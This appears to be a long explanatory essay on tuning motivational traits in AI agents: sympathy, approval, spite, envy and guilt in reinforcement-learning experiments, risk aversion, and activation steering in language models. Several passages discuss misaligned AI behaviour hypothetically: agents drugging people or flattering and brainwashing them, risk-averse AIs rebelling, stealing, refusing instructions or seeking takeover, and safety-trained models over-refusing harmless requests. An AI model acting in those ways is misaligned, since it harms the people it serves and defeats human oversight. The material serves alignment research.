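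This equation has no term for approval. Byrnes thinks that sympathy and the desire for approval come from the same innate circuit in two kinds of everyday situation. *f* is positive both when a friend enjoys a meal and when a friend enjoys the agent's joke, so doubling *k* would make the agent both more compassionate and more eager for praise. A designer who wanted only the compassion would have to change something else, perhaps the agent's upbringing. Byrnes suggests that an AI could develop sympathy by watching videos of people, but would need live contact to develop a desire for approval, because people in a video don't react to whoever is watching.

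The friend and enemy rows may be easier to separate. Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus run them, even if the groups work in similar ways. The mouse experiments are compatible with this, since the cells for parental care and the cells for attack lie in different parts of the hypothalamus. But attacking a rival is much simpler than enjoying his bad luck, which the experiments didn't test. Byrnes also expects separate circuits for play, loneliness, love, lust and the wish to be feared, though he sees little use for them in making AI safe.

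### Leaving out spite

In this model, a designer can easily remove spite by fixing *s* as always positive. The agent then never treats anyone as an enemy, so neither enemy reward can occur. Byrnes calls this an obvious thing to try, but when he asks whether it is a good idea, he answers "Maybe!"

Byrnes thinks an agent without spite would still stand up to bullies. Sympathy for the victims would give it a reason to stop a bully, and it could work out how through ordinary planning. It would regret the bully's discomfort but accept it if the victims stood to suffer more.

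This answer works better for sympathy than for approval. In Byrnes's model, people want someone's approval more when the thought of that person is more arousing, provided they see the person as a friend. A threatening person is highly arousing, so an agent that can't see anyone as an enemy may want the bully's approval too, and hesitate to confront him. Byrnes points out that programmers could choose whose approval the agent wants, using software that recognises faces and voices. They would have to do this in addition to removing spite.

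His main worry is that removing an emotion could damage the agent's understanding of other people. The circuit detects echoes of other people's feelings in the agent's own emotional responses. An agent that has never felt spite might produce no such echo, and so fail to respond properly when a human is spiteful. It might mistake a cruel remark for a clumsy joke. The agent could still learn by observation that some people enjoy hurting their rivals, but this knowledge would not automatically reach the circuit that produces its social rewards.

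Byrnes mentions a few ways around this. The designer could keep spite very weak, or include it for only part of the training. Or the AI could learn about human emotions by watching people, and programmers could then find those concepts inside it and label them by hand. The labels could go out of date as the AI kept learning, but updating them is also risky, because the AI will eventually meet situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers intended.

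One reader of the post objected that friendship and enmity probably can't be separated, because whatever leads an agent to form alliances will also tend to give it adversaries, especially as it becomes more capable. An agent without spite could learn to oppose people who threaten its friends. It might also come to welcome signs that an attacker is in trouble, because they predict relief for the victims, much as people come to value money. But if its response to others' pain is fixed as negative, the attacker's pain would still count against that pleasure. The objection is therefore a good reason to test for learned hostility, but a weaker reason to expect cruelty for its own sake.

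### Balancing sympathy and approval

Removing spite leaves sympathy and the desire for approval, and Byrnes thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous. A very capable agent that cared only about how people felt would look for whatever produced the most pleasure, and might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He argues that in humans, the desire for approval restrains this tendency. It develops into pride, respect for other people's preferences and a wish to follow social norms, even when nobody is watching.

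Suppose an agent can either cook dinner for a friend or secretly drug him into bliss. Dinner gives the friend 3 units of pleasure and the drug gives him 10. The agent expects 2 units of approval for the dinner, while the thought of what the friend would say about the drug is worth −8. If *w* is the weight on sympathy and approval has a weight of 1, the totals are

dinner: 3*w* + 2

drug: 10*w* − 8.

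Dinner outscores the drug 5 to 2 at a weight of 1, but the drug outscores dinner 12 to 8 at a weight of 2. The scores are equal at a weight of about 1.4, so as the designer raises the weight, an agent that has only seemed to get kinder can suddenly do something terrible.

This makes Byrnes's earlier idea of raising compassion beyond anything found in humans look risky unless the desire for approval rises too. If both come from one circuit, strengthening it would raise them together and keep dinner ahead. But Byrnes expects that too much desire for approval could make an agent flatter people or lie to them, and that a sufficiently powerful agent might brainwash people into admiring it.

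He argues that a good balance exists. Extremely strong sympathy would override every other motive and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between must do something useful without taking over. He presents this as a debate with a pessimist, who replies that the argument isn't conclusive and leaves the right strength unspecified. The pessimist has a point, because the range in which sympathy matters without overriding everything else could still include strengths at which the agent occasionally drugs someone. The right strength may also change as the agent becomes more capable and finds options its designers never considered.

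### Motives and the machinery they share

Personality psychology offers a broader account of which traits might have their own settings. In *A general motivational architecture for human and animal personality*, Del Giudice argues that personalities differ because motivational processes work differently. He describes motivational systems, each with a built-in goal such as physical safety, status, friendship, mating or the care of offspring. When something affects one of these goals, the system triggers an emotion such as fear or shame.

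Separate motives still have to share one body. In Del Giudice's scheme, a general goal-pursuit system maintains a list of current aims, whatever motive they serve, and selects which to act on. Mood mechanisms track successes and failures across all the motives and adjust many systems at once. Other mechanisms produce the basic impulses to approach or avoid things.

A person could therefore be cautious because their safety system reacts strongly to danger, because a run of failures has lowered their mood, or because they have a strong general tendency to avoid things. Reducing the safety system's sensitivity would help most in the first case and should have little direct effect on friendship or mating. Weakening avoidance in general would reduce caution in all three cases, but it would also affect how the person responds to rejection, disgust and shame. Del Giudice traces impulsivity and conscientiousness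 to the machinery for pursuing goals and for approach and avoidance, so those traits are probably harder to change alone than, for example, an interest in caring for the young.

The scheme is a theory of functions, and Del Giudice says parts of it are speculative. He doesn't try to match its components to brain circuits, so a designer can't use it to decide which cells to copy. Byrnes hopes to make that connection by reconciling research on human personality with his account of the social drives. He writes that nobody yet understands in detail how genetic settings lead to different adult dispositions.

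## Could jealousy be removed without losing fairness?

In an earlier version of his post on editing the human social drives, Byrnes suggested that a sense of fairness might develop from the same innate reactions as jealousy. If so, an AI without those reactions would have no motive of its own to make the world fairer. He said he didn't know whether this was true. When a reader asked about research on jealousy circuits, he said he didn't think any existed.

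"Jealousy" can mean several things. The Finnish twin study that estimated the heritability of jealousy measured only romantic jealousy, the fear of losing a partner to a rival. The oxytocin experiment examined gloating and envy, which is the pain of seeing someone else with something one wants. Economists and developmental psychologists usually study a simpler dislike of having less than others, which they infer from people's choices. Byrnes probably meant something close to envy, because he guessed that a single circuit lies behind jealousy and schadenfreude. The experiments relevant to his conjecture measure the dislike of having less, so they can't show what would happen if an agent lacked romantic jealousy.

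### Separate weights for having less and having more

The standard model comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999. They wanted to explain why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when bargaining with one other person, and why people pay to punish free riders. Their answer was that some people care about equity. If one person receives *x* and another receives *y*, the first person's utility is

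*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

The weight α measures how much the person dislikes having less than others, and β measures how much they dislike having more. (This α is unrelated to the learning rate.) When there are several other people, the model averages the gaps. Researchers often call the two weights envy and guilt, although the model describes choices, not feelings.

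Suppose the proposer in the ultimatum game offers a share *s* of a pie of size 1. When *s* is below one half, a responder who accepts ends up 1 − 2*s* behind. Accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) and refusing is worth 0, so the responder accepts only if

*s* ≥ α / (1 + 2α).

A responder with α = 1 refuses anything below a third. A responder with α = 0 accepts any offer at all.

The proposer keeps 1 − *s* and is 1 − 2*s* ahead, so an accepted offer is worth

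(1 − *s*) − β(1 − 2*s*) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)*s*.

If β is above 0.5, the proposer's utility rises with the offered share *s*, so the proposer offers half of the total, regardless of the minimum the responder would have accepted. If β is below 0.5, the proposer offers as little as the responder will accept.

| | Responder with α = 1 | Responder with α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer with β = 0.6 | offers 1/2 | offers 1/2 |
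| Proposer with β = 0.2 | offers 1/3 | offers 0 |

If a designer sets an agent's α to 0 and leaves its β at 0.6, the agent still treats others fairly but no longer insists on fair treatment for itself, so selfish people would have no reason to offer it anything.

An agent without jealousy might still refuse bad offers if it plans ahead. If refusing 0.1 today raises tomorrow's offer from 0.1 to 0.4, the agent gives up 0.1 and gains 0.3 a round later. Byrnes similarly argues that an agent without spite could still stand up to bullies by planning. But this only works when the other person, or someone who hears about the refusal, will deal with the agent again.

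The model also leaves out fairness between other people, which is most of what people mean by a fair world. Suppose an agent has 10 and two other people have 10 between them. The agent's guilt is the same whether they have 5 each or one has 9 and the other 1, because the average gap is 5 in both cases. It has no envy in either case, since nobody has more than it does. An agent that cares about fairness between other people needs another term in its reward function.

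### Envious and guilty learning agents

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, put these weights into the reward functions of reinforcement-learning agents. In a game that lasts many steps, agents earn their rewards at different times, so the team compared running totals. Each agent's total *e* shrinks a little at every step and grows by whatever the agent has just earned:

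new *e* = γλ × old *e* + reward.

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly past rewards fade. At every step, the agent loses α times its average shortfall and β times its average lead.

The penalty for a lead continues until the lead has faded, so even a small weight β can have a large effect. If the totals shrink by 5% per step, an agent that eats one more apple than everyone else incurs a total penalty of β × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 20β. At β = 0.05, this cancels the value of the apple.

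In the simplest tests, two agents collected apples in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. In one version, the poorer agent could destroy the richer agent's remaining apples, and envious agents did so even though they gained no apples from it. In another, one agent started with all the apples and could send the ones it hadn't eaten to the other room. Guilty agents did this significantly more often than selfish ones, although it could only reduce their own supply.

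The main experiments put five agents in two grid-world games where each apple is worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when waste fills a nearby river. Removing waste earns nothing, so each agent does best by eating while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples and never grow back in a patch the agents have stripped bare. Each agent does best by eating quickly, even though the group would do better if everyone held back. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to fire a beam that fines another agent 50 points.

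| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty agents | In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group collected far more apples. | Groups did slightly better than selfish ones. |
| Envious agents | Groups cooperated no more than selfish ones. | Groups ate much more sustainably, even with only one envious agent in five. |

Guilt works well in Cleanup because an agent that is ahead can quickly close the gap by cleaning, which creates apples for the others. The signal is noisier in Harvest because whether an agent should hold back depends on how the apples are arranged, and that changes from moment to moment.

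The envious agents in Harvest policed the others. An agent that strips a patch pulls ahead for a while, and an envious agent can close the gap by 49 points with a single fine. Because the greedy agent loses points right after overeating, it learns to hold back long before it could have learned from the loss of future apples. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, the policing stopped working. Each fine also destroyed as much reward as 51 apples provide.

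Guilty agents avoided this waste, but a selfish minority could live off their work. Guilt helped only when most of the group had it.

The agents that had guilt without envy show that treating others fairly doesn't require a dislike of having less. But the programmers set the weights for guilt and envy separately, so the experiment can't show whether the two have a common source in humans. The experiment also suggests that removing envy from one agent among many selfish ones could remove the group's only check on greed.

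### Later tests of guilt without envy

More recent experiments make envy look less useful. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) rebuilt Hughes and colleagues' agents with a different learning algorithm. They tried many combinations of the two weights, kept the best, and trained new agents with it. In Clean Up, their version of the same game, the best combination for groups of three and of seven had an envy weight of exactly 0.

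They also trained benevolent agents, whose reward simply rises with the average reward of the others. This is close to sympathy without any sense of fairness. In groups of three, the agents collected the following numbers of apples:

| Agents' social reward | Group total | Richest | Middle | Poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 373 | 172 | 153 | 48 |
| Guilt only (β = 0.03) | 820 | 361 | 243 | 216 |
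| Benevolence | 1,010 | 585 | 425 | 0 |

The benevolent agents produced the most, but one of them earned nothing. Increasing compassion may therefore not be enough to keep an agent fair once envy is removed. Guilt alone more than doubled production and led to much fairer sharing. With seven agents, however, the guilty group collected 345 apples and the selfish group 313, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

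Another of their games, Escape Room, tests whether agents take turns at an unpleasant job. With five agents, three must pull a lever and lose 1 point each before the other two can leave and earn 10 points each. Agents with guilt and no envy reached the best possible total of 17, but the same three pulled the lever every time. Benevolent agents divided the work the same way, so the absence of envy probably didn't cause the unequal division.

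To spread the losses, the team gave the agents a memory of past rounds and discounted an agent's gains if it had usually been ahead. The agents then shared the lever-pulling in all eight test runs. The worst-off agent earned 1.27 points per round instead of losing 1, but the group total fell to about 13 because the wrong number of agents often pulled the lever. The change worked by extending the memory behind guilt, and it did not require agents to resent being behind.

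Guilt also seems to make agents less willing to gamble when the outcome affects a partner. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, trained pairs of agents to choose between a safe payoff and a lottery that also affected a partner. When a gamble turned out badly for the partner, the agent that had chosen it lost reward in proportion to a guilt weight. The agents, which had no envy term, took the safe option 10% of the time with no guilt, 40% at a weight of 1 and 46% at a weight of 1.118, while people in a similar task chose it 48% of the time. The close match at 1.118 means little because Mehta and Shah estimated that weight from human happiness ratings with a standard error of 7.39, and they trained each kind of agent only once. Their guilt term penalizes an agent for causing a bad outcome for its partner, even if the partner is still better off than the agent.

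The policing in Harvest hasn't proved reliable. When Mohamed and colleagues trained seven agents that disliked both having less and having more, the group averaged −1,935 points, while selfish agents earned 211. Only fines could have pushed the total so low. The margin of error was ±4,576, so a few very bad runs may explain the average. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) tested pairs of agents in Harvest and found that inequity-averse agents earned less than any other kind, including selfish ones, though the comparison used a single random seed. Policing may work when one agent punishes four others but fail when many agents punish each other.

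Envy can also do damage when agents start with unequal advantages. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, gave five agents in Harvest 1.5 points per apple and another five only 0.5. Because the poorer agents could never catch up, they were penalized so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving. Under a related method that rewards agents for matching the group's average, the poorer agents specifically attacked the richer ones.

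Demir and colleagues kept the envy term but changed what the agents compared. They rescaled each agent's running total to its own range:

adjusted *e* = (*e* − lowest *e* so far) / (highest *e* so far − lowest *e* so far).

An agent at 6 on a range from 0 to 12 and another at 2 on a range from 0 to 4 both score 0.5 after rescaling, so neither envies the other. Both groups of agents then cooperated actively. The team also changed how agents learned about each other's rewards, so the rescaling may not fully explain the cooperation. Still, a designer unwilling to remove envy might be able to make it less harmful by changing how agents compare themselves.

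### Fairness that never wants anyone to have less

Envy makes an agent willing to destroy other people's gains because, in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, another person's good fortune can lower the agent's utility. A designer could choose a formula in which this never happens. Wei and colleagues used one from economics:

*U* = (*w*₁*r*₁^ρ + *w*₂*r*₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ).

Each *r* is the future reward of one agent, and each *w* is the weight on that agent. The agents include the one using the formula. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. When ρ is lower, an extra point of reward counts for more if it goes to someone who has little.

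With ρ = 0.5, equal weights and two agents, the utility is 4 if both have a reward of 4. If the other agent's reward rises to 9, the utility rises to 6.25, so the first agent has no reason for envy. But if the first agent has 0 and the other has 8, the utility is only 2, although the total reward is the same as when both had 4. The formula also covers fairness between other people. Two strangers with 5 each contribute more than two strangers with 9 and 1, because √5 + √5 is about 4.5 and √9 + √1 is 4.

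In a difficult version of Cleanup, where the cleaning tool failed half the time, both of Wei's agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for agents with the older inequity-averse reward. Wei's agents also collected more than twice as many apples. But they rarely punished free riders, which could be a weakness in a group that includes selfish agents.

When Wei and colleagues set the weight on the other agent very high, the rewards and the work became much less equal, which fits the result for Mohamed's benevolent agents. In human choices, strong concern for others may do less harm to fairness. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) compared people's actual choices with two versions of Fehr and Schmidt's model, one based mostly on envy and the other mostly on guilt. Once the model gave a large weight to the other person's payoff, guilt added little to the explanation,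 because altruism already limited how far ahead people would go. But a single choice between two people can't leave one of them always doing the cleaning, as a long game can.

All these reward functions require an agent to know how well others are doing. Mohamed and colleagues trained some agents that couldn't see each other's rewards. Each agent learned a model that predicted its own reward and used it to estimate what it would have received in another agent's place. This resembles Byrnes's idea that people understand others' feelings through faint versions of their own.

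In Clean Up with five agents, this worked better than seeing the true rewards, as long as the agents also estimated what each agent was about to earn. Without that forecast, an agent that cleans seems badly off even when apples are about to grow for it. When each agent could see only part of the map, the forecasts misled them about who was ahead, and the simplest version of these agents earned nothing. A brainlike agent with a strong sense of guilt could similarly do harm by misjudging who is worse off.

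### Which kind of fairness comes first in children?

If fairness grows out of envy, children should dislike having less than others before they dislike having more. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept or reject a division of sweets or snacks, and rejecting it left both with none.

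By middle childhood, children in all seven societies studied rejected divisions that gave them less than another child. Children in only three of the societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, also rejected divisions that gave them more, according to Harvard. In an earlier American study, Blake and McAuliffe had found that children aged 4 to 7 rejected unequal divisions only when they got less, while 8-year-olds also rejected them when they got more.

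The order partly reflects how many sweets a child gives up by rejecting a division. The unequal divisions were 1 sweet against 4, so rejecting the smaller share means giving up one sweet and rejecting the larger share means giving up four. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, α is the weight on getting less than the other child and β is the weight on getting more. A child rejects the smaller share if 1 − 3α is below 0, which requires an α above 1/3, and rejects the larger share if 4 − 3β is below 0, which requires a β above 4/3. A child who disliked both kinds of inequality equally, with both weights at 1, would therefore reject getting less and accept getting more. The younger children may have felt some guilt about getting more, but not enough to give up four sweets.

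Other experiments have found fair behaviour at younger ages. In 2011 Katharina Hamann and colleagues had pairs of three-year-olds pull in a board together to get rewards, and let one child end up with more. The child with more often handed over enough to make the shares equal, and did so more often after working together than when the rewards came without work. In 2012 Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson asked children aged 6 to 8 to divide five erasers between two other children. Most threw the fifth one away rather than give one child more. Envy can't directly explain this, because the children making the decision had nothing to gain or lose.

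### The capuchin experiments

If monkeys dislike having less than others but don't mind having more, that would suggest that envy also evolved before the dislike of having more. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys, which would normally trade a token for a piece of cucumber, often refused when they saw another monkey get a grape for the same token. The monkeys that received grapes were not reluctant to trade, so the experiment was at most evidence of envy.

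Later experiments cast doubt even on that. In 2006, Peter Roma and colleagues found that capuchins rejected a poorer food if they had previously received a better one, whatever their partner got. The same year, Dominique Dubreuil and colleagues found that the sight of better food could explain refusals without any comparison with another monkey. Brosnan and de Waal's group replicated the original effect in 2007, but other laboratories have mostly failed to.

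In 2024 Oded Ritov and colleagues pooled the raw data from 23 studies covering 18 species and found no good evidence that animals reject food because another animal has been given more. A monkey that refuses cucumber may be disappointed because it expected a grape. The capuchin experiments therefore give a designer little reason to think that fairness evolved from envy.

### Does the order show that fairness grows from envy?

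Even if every child came to dislike having less than others before disliking having more, the second dislike could be a separate drive that matures later, or something children learn from adults. The differences between societies suggest that learning matters. In Byrnes's model, a child who wants approval could learn to share because adults praise sharing, even if the child felt no envy.

His model also includes a route to fairness that does require envy. A child who has hated getting less might feel a faint version of that displeasure when a friend gets less. An agent that had never minded having less wouldn't feel this, although it could still respond to the friend's obvious sadness. So removing envy before the agent starts learning might weaken its sense of fairness without eliminating it.

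To test whether fairness depends on envy, an experimenter could give two groups of agents sympathy and a desire for approval but no built-in guilt, add envy to only one group, and compare how fairly the groups learn to share. Hughes and colleagues' agents can't be used for this test because they had guilt from the start. But a designer could write guilt directly into the reward function, as Hughes and colleagues did, instead of relying on envy to produce it.

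## Could caution be raised or lowered alone?

Suppose an agent can take a sure 4 points or gamble on getting 0 or 10 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so an agent that keeps taking the 4 is cautious. A designer can produce this behaviour with at least five different settings, and each also changes something else.

### Five ways to turn down the same gamble

Each extra point may matter less to the agent the more points it has. If its utility is the square root of its points, a 50% chance of 10 points and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of ½ × √10, or about 1.58, the same as a sure 2.5 points. The agent therefore prefers a sure 4 points to the gamble.

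The agent may instead learn more from bad surprises than from good ones. Each time it gambles, it corrects its estimate *V* upwards after a 10 and downwards after a 0. With equal learning rates, the corrections balance at 5. If bad surprises count twice as much, they balance when

10 − *V* = 2 × (*V* − 0),

which gives 3.33.

Extra weight on losses can have the same effect. If the agent treats the sure 4 as already its own, the gamble offers a gain of 6 or a loss of 4. When losses count double, the loss weighs 8 against a gain of 6. The agent would gamble only if the sure amount were below 3.33.

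Another agent might ignore the best outcomes and average only the worst ones. Engineers call this average conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If the agent ignores the best quarter of outcomes, two thirds of the rest are 0 and one third are 10, so the average is again 3.33.

Finally, the agent may explore too little. Suppose it takes its first result as its estimate of the gamble and never returns to an option that looks worse. Half of such agents will get 0 on their first try and take the sure 4 from then on, although none is risk-averse.

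| Setting | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility | 2.5 | As the agent gets richer, further gains count for less beside its other drives. |
| Losses count double | 3.33 | It won't swap something worth 10 for something worth 15, even when nothing is uncertain. |
| Bad surprises count double | 3.33 | It takes longer to get over one bad experience. |
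| Best quarter of outcomes ignored | 3.33 | A one-in-ten chance of 10 is worth nothing to it. |
| Little exploration | Depends on its first results | It misses good options that it has never tried. |

Slow recovery from a bad surprise can become permanent. Suppose an option has always paid 10 and then pays 0 once by a fluke. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its estimate to 9, while one with a rate of 0.2 for bad surprises lowers it to 8. If another option pays a sure 8.5, the first agent stays and the second switches. Unless the second agent explores, it never finds out that the 0 was a fluke. More exploration would solve this, but it would also send the agent back to options that really are dangerous.

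### Which settings make people and animals cautious?

Yael Niv and colleagues tested whether people's caution comes from how they learn. Participants chose between symbols without being told what each one paid. For example, one always paid 20 cents, and another paid 40 cents or nothing with equal chance. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) reviews the results. A model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises fitted people's choices better than a standard model or one with curved utility. More cautious people had higher learning rates for bad surprises. The team estimated those rates from the choices themselves, so the correlation alone is weak evidence, but brain activity in a reward region also tracked the learned values. The opposite imbalance, with higher learning rates for good surprises, may explain why some cautious Parkinson's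 patients become gamblers when they take dopamine drugs.

Recent luck also affects caution. Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021) found in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* that people took more risks just after a good surprise and fewer after a bad one. Neither curved utility nor changing learning rates could explain this. If a brainlike agent worked the same way, a designer who tested it after a run of successes would underestimate its caution.

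Caution about gains may not extend to losses. In *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, the agents pass each prediction error through a utility function, and with a suitable function they treat risky gains and risky losses differently, as people often do. Suppose an agent takes the square root of the size of each gain or loss. A sure loss of 4 then counts as −2, and an even chance of losing 10 or nothing counts as −1.58, so the agent gambles. Someone who had tested it only with gains would not expect it to take a large risk to avoid being switched off.

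Pessimism about one's own future choices can also spread fear to safe places. In a model that Mahajan and Seymour describe, an agent values a situation partly by the best action it could take next and partly by the worst. Suppose an agent would lose 10 points by falling into a pit but can always walk away without losing any. If it expects to choose well, the place beside the pit is worth 0. If it gives equal weight to the best and worst actions, that place is worth −5, one step further back is worth −2.5, and two steps back −1.25, so the agent begins to avoid all three. Sam Zorowitz and colleagues used this model to explain why people with anxiety disorders avoid things only distantly connected to a threat.

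In mice, two of these explanations may overlap. Shen and Dayan modelled how mice approach an unfamiliar object, and reproduced the range from brave to timid by varying both the focus on bad outcomes and the animal's prior beliefs about danger. Reducing the focus on bad outcomes might not make a mouse much bolder if it is timid because it expects a predator.

### What caution costs

An agent that takes the guaranteed 4 points a hundred times gets 400 points. One that gambles every time averages 500 and has about a 2% chance of finishing below 400. Caution that looks sensible for a single choice can therefore lower an agent's total over many choices.

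Raising caution can also slow learning. Mahajan and Seymour cite theoretical results showing that stricter safety limits make an agent learn about rewards more slowly, and that agents more sensitive to risk need more experience. These results concern broad classes of algorithms and don't show how much a particular agent's learning would slow.

Some forms of caution may help an agent more than they hinder it. The review describes a maze-navigating robot with separate learning systems for reward and punishment. Learning to avoid pain early on helped it reach its goals later. Keeping the systems separate also stops a large reward from erasing the memory of a danger. Adjusting the punishment system alone would be more targeted than changing a learning rate that the whole agent shares, although the robot might keep avoiding a place long after it had become safe.

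### Paying cautious AIs not to rebel

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want developers to make AIs cautious on purpose, in case their goals turn out to be bad. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they imagine an AI that wants to make paperclips and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values every extra unit of resources equally, nobody can buy its cooperation for less than half the universe. They suggest training AIs to value wealth *w*, in dollars, according to

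*u* = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

This curve is almost flat after a few hundred dollars, and no amount of wealth can push it above 1. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will really pay it. It then prefers an offer of *x* dollars to rebellion if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5,

which is true from about $394. Spread over time, that comes to roughly 10 cents a day.

The shape of the curve matters because some cautious agents change their minds when they consider many choices together. An agent with square-root utility turns down our gamble once but would accept a hundred of them as a package, because the package has an expected utility of about 22.3 and a sure 400 has a utility of 20. An agent with Thornley and MacAskill's curve that turns down each of several independent gambles also turns down the whole package, and its wealth doesn't affect its choices.

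Too much caution would produce a different kind of misbehaviour. Suppose the AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With the curve above, it cooperates. If the designer raises the curve's 0.01 to 0.1, stealing is worth 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so the more cautious AI steals the $10.

A cautious AI might also disobey. Thornley and MacAskill consider one that cares only about human welfare and is told to do something that would almost certainly help people greatly, but would slightly raise the risk of a terrible future. Suppose the same curve applies to welfare, starting from 0. A loss of 1,000 units has a utility of about −22,000, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of it lowers expected utility by about 2.2. No gain can raise utility by more than 1, so the AI refuses. They also suggest that such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse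 fates. They therefore advise against combining this kind of caution with the goal of maximising welfare, and think it fits better with an AI that mainly wants to follow instructions.

A cautious AI that is paid only when people like its advice has a strong reason to flatter them. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying for some of its work later, once people can judge whether it was good.

### Caution is not kindness

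Byrnes points out in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that risk aversion is very different from niceness. A ruthless AI that is afraid of getting caught will wait until it has a really good plan. Its switch from waiting to rebelling could be abrupt. In the paperclip example, an AI that sees a 51% chance of payment turns down a rebellion with a 50% chance of success, but rebels if the chance rises to 52%, however much people offer. Until then, its behaviour might look the same as a kind AI's.

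Thornley and MacAskill accept that their scheme won't restrain an AI that is almost certain of winning. They hope that weaker AIs, which still have something to fear, will help people make later ones safe. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that the scheme would remove the warning that a failed rebellion gives. The reply was that an AI could provide similar evidence, without doing damage, by revealing its bad goals in exchange for payment. But that again depends on the AI expecting people to keep their promise to pay.

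What an agent is cautious about may matter as much as how cautious it is. Byrnes says he is averse to the risk of being dishonest, even in private, because he sees himself as an honest person. If an agent cared only about avoiding detection, the same aversion to risk would make it lie more carefully.

### Training language models to be cautious

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned with small prizes carries over to enormous ones. Their main model chose the safe option in about 2% of the questions with astronomical stakes before training, around 70% after fine-tuning on small gambles, and 39% with activation steering. This suggests that caution in one setting carries over only partly to another.

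*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) later examined side effects on other traits. Thornley, a member of the team, had warned with MacAskill that a model trained to be cautious might take on a whole timid or unambitious personality. The team wrote first-person descriptions of a cautious character, including the line "I am risk-averse, not timid", and then trained four models to answer as they would if given the description.

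Changing the models' caution mostly didn't affect their other traits or abilities. Their interest in power changed only modestly, their interest in wealth hardly changed, and their scores on a test of general knowledge stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models' scores. But all four became more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. One also became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

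The impatience might come from human writing, in which cautious people often distrust promises about the future. A brainlike agent doesn't have to learn that link, because its discount factor is a separate setting. The team measured these side effects with questionnaires, so the models may not act as impatiently as they answer. If they do act that impatiently, paying them later becomes more expensive. The $394 offer has to grow to about $633 if paid after five years at a discount rate of 10% a year, and to about $3,000 at 50%.

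Training a model for other traits can also make it more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, fine-tuned five models to be harmless, helpful and honest, and then offered them investments. One bet had a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much, an average gain of about 15 cents per dollar. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowered its risk appetite by 2–8%, and some models stopped investing altogether. Telling them to be bolder didn't reverse the change. When the models read companies' earnings calls and forecast their investment, light training sometimes made the forecasts more accurate, but heavy training made them too low.

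A more familiar version of this problem occurs when a safety-trained model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, because it resembles a dangerous one. The logic is the same as in the icy yard example. If a helpful answer earns 1 point and a harmful one loses 10, the model should refuse when it estimates the chance of harm at above about 9%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that limit to about 1%, so the model also refuses requests with an estimated 3% chance of harm. Better judgement about which requests are harmful would reduce these refusals without lowering the penalty.

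Another option is to leave the degree of caution adjustable. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that lets users set, while it runs, how strongly it avoids rare but severely harmful answers. Earlier methods needed a separate model for each level. With this model, a user could choose more caution for medical questions than for help with a story, although a higher setting might still bring more needless refusals.

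## What else changes when one trait is steered inside a language model?

Unlike training a language model to be cautious, activation steering does not change the model's weights, so researchers can test many traits on the same model and see what else changes.

### Building and adding a trait vector

A language model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, it holds a list of several thousand numbers called activations. A few dozen layers each add to this list in turn, and the model uses the final list to predict the next token.

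To build a vector for nervousness, a researcher has the model answer some questions as a nervous person would, and then as a calm person would. The researcher records the activations at each layer, averages them over each set of answers and subtracts:

*v* = average with the trait − average without it.

To steer, the researcher picks a layer and a strength α, and adds a multiple of the vector to the activations *h* as the model writes:

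new *h* = *h* + α*v*.

A negative α suppresses the trait. Suppose the list had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 2) in the nervous answers and (1, 2) in the calm ones. The vector would be (2, 0), and steering with α = 0.5 would add 1 to the first number and leave the second unchanged.

The vector captures every average difference between the two sets of answers, so if the nervous answers were also longer, steering with it would make the model wordier too.

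The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer where the vector is added. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a vector for carelessness. Adding it at layer 20 raised the model's carelessness from 3 to 84 on a 100-point scale. Adding it at the same strength at layer 15 or layer 25 raised carelessness to less than 20.

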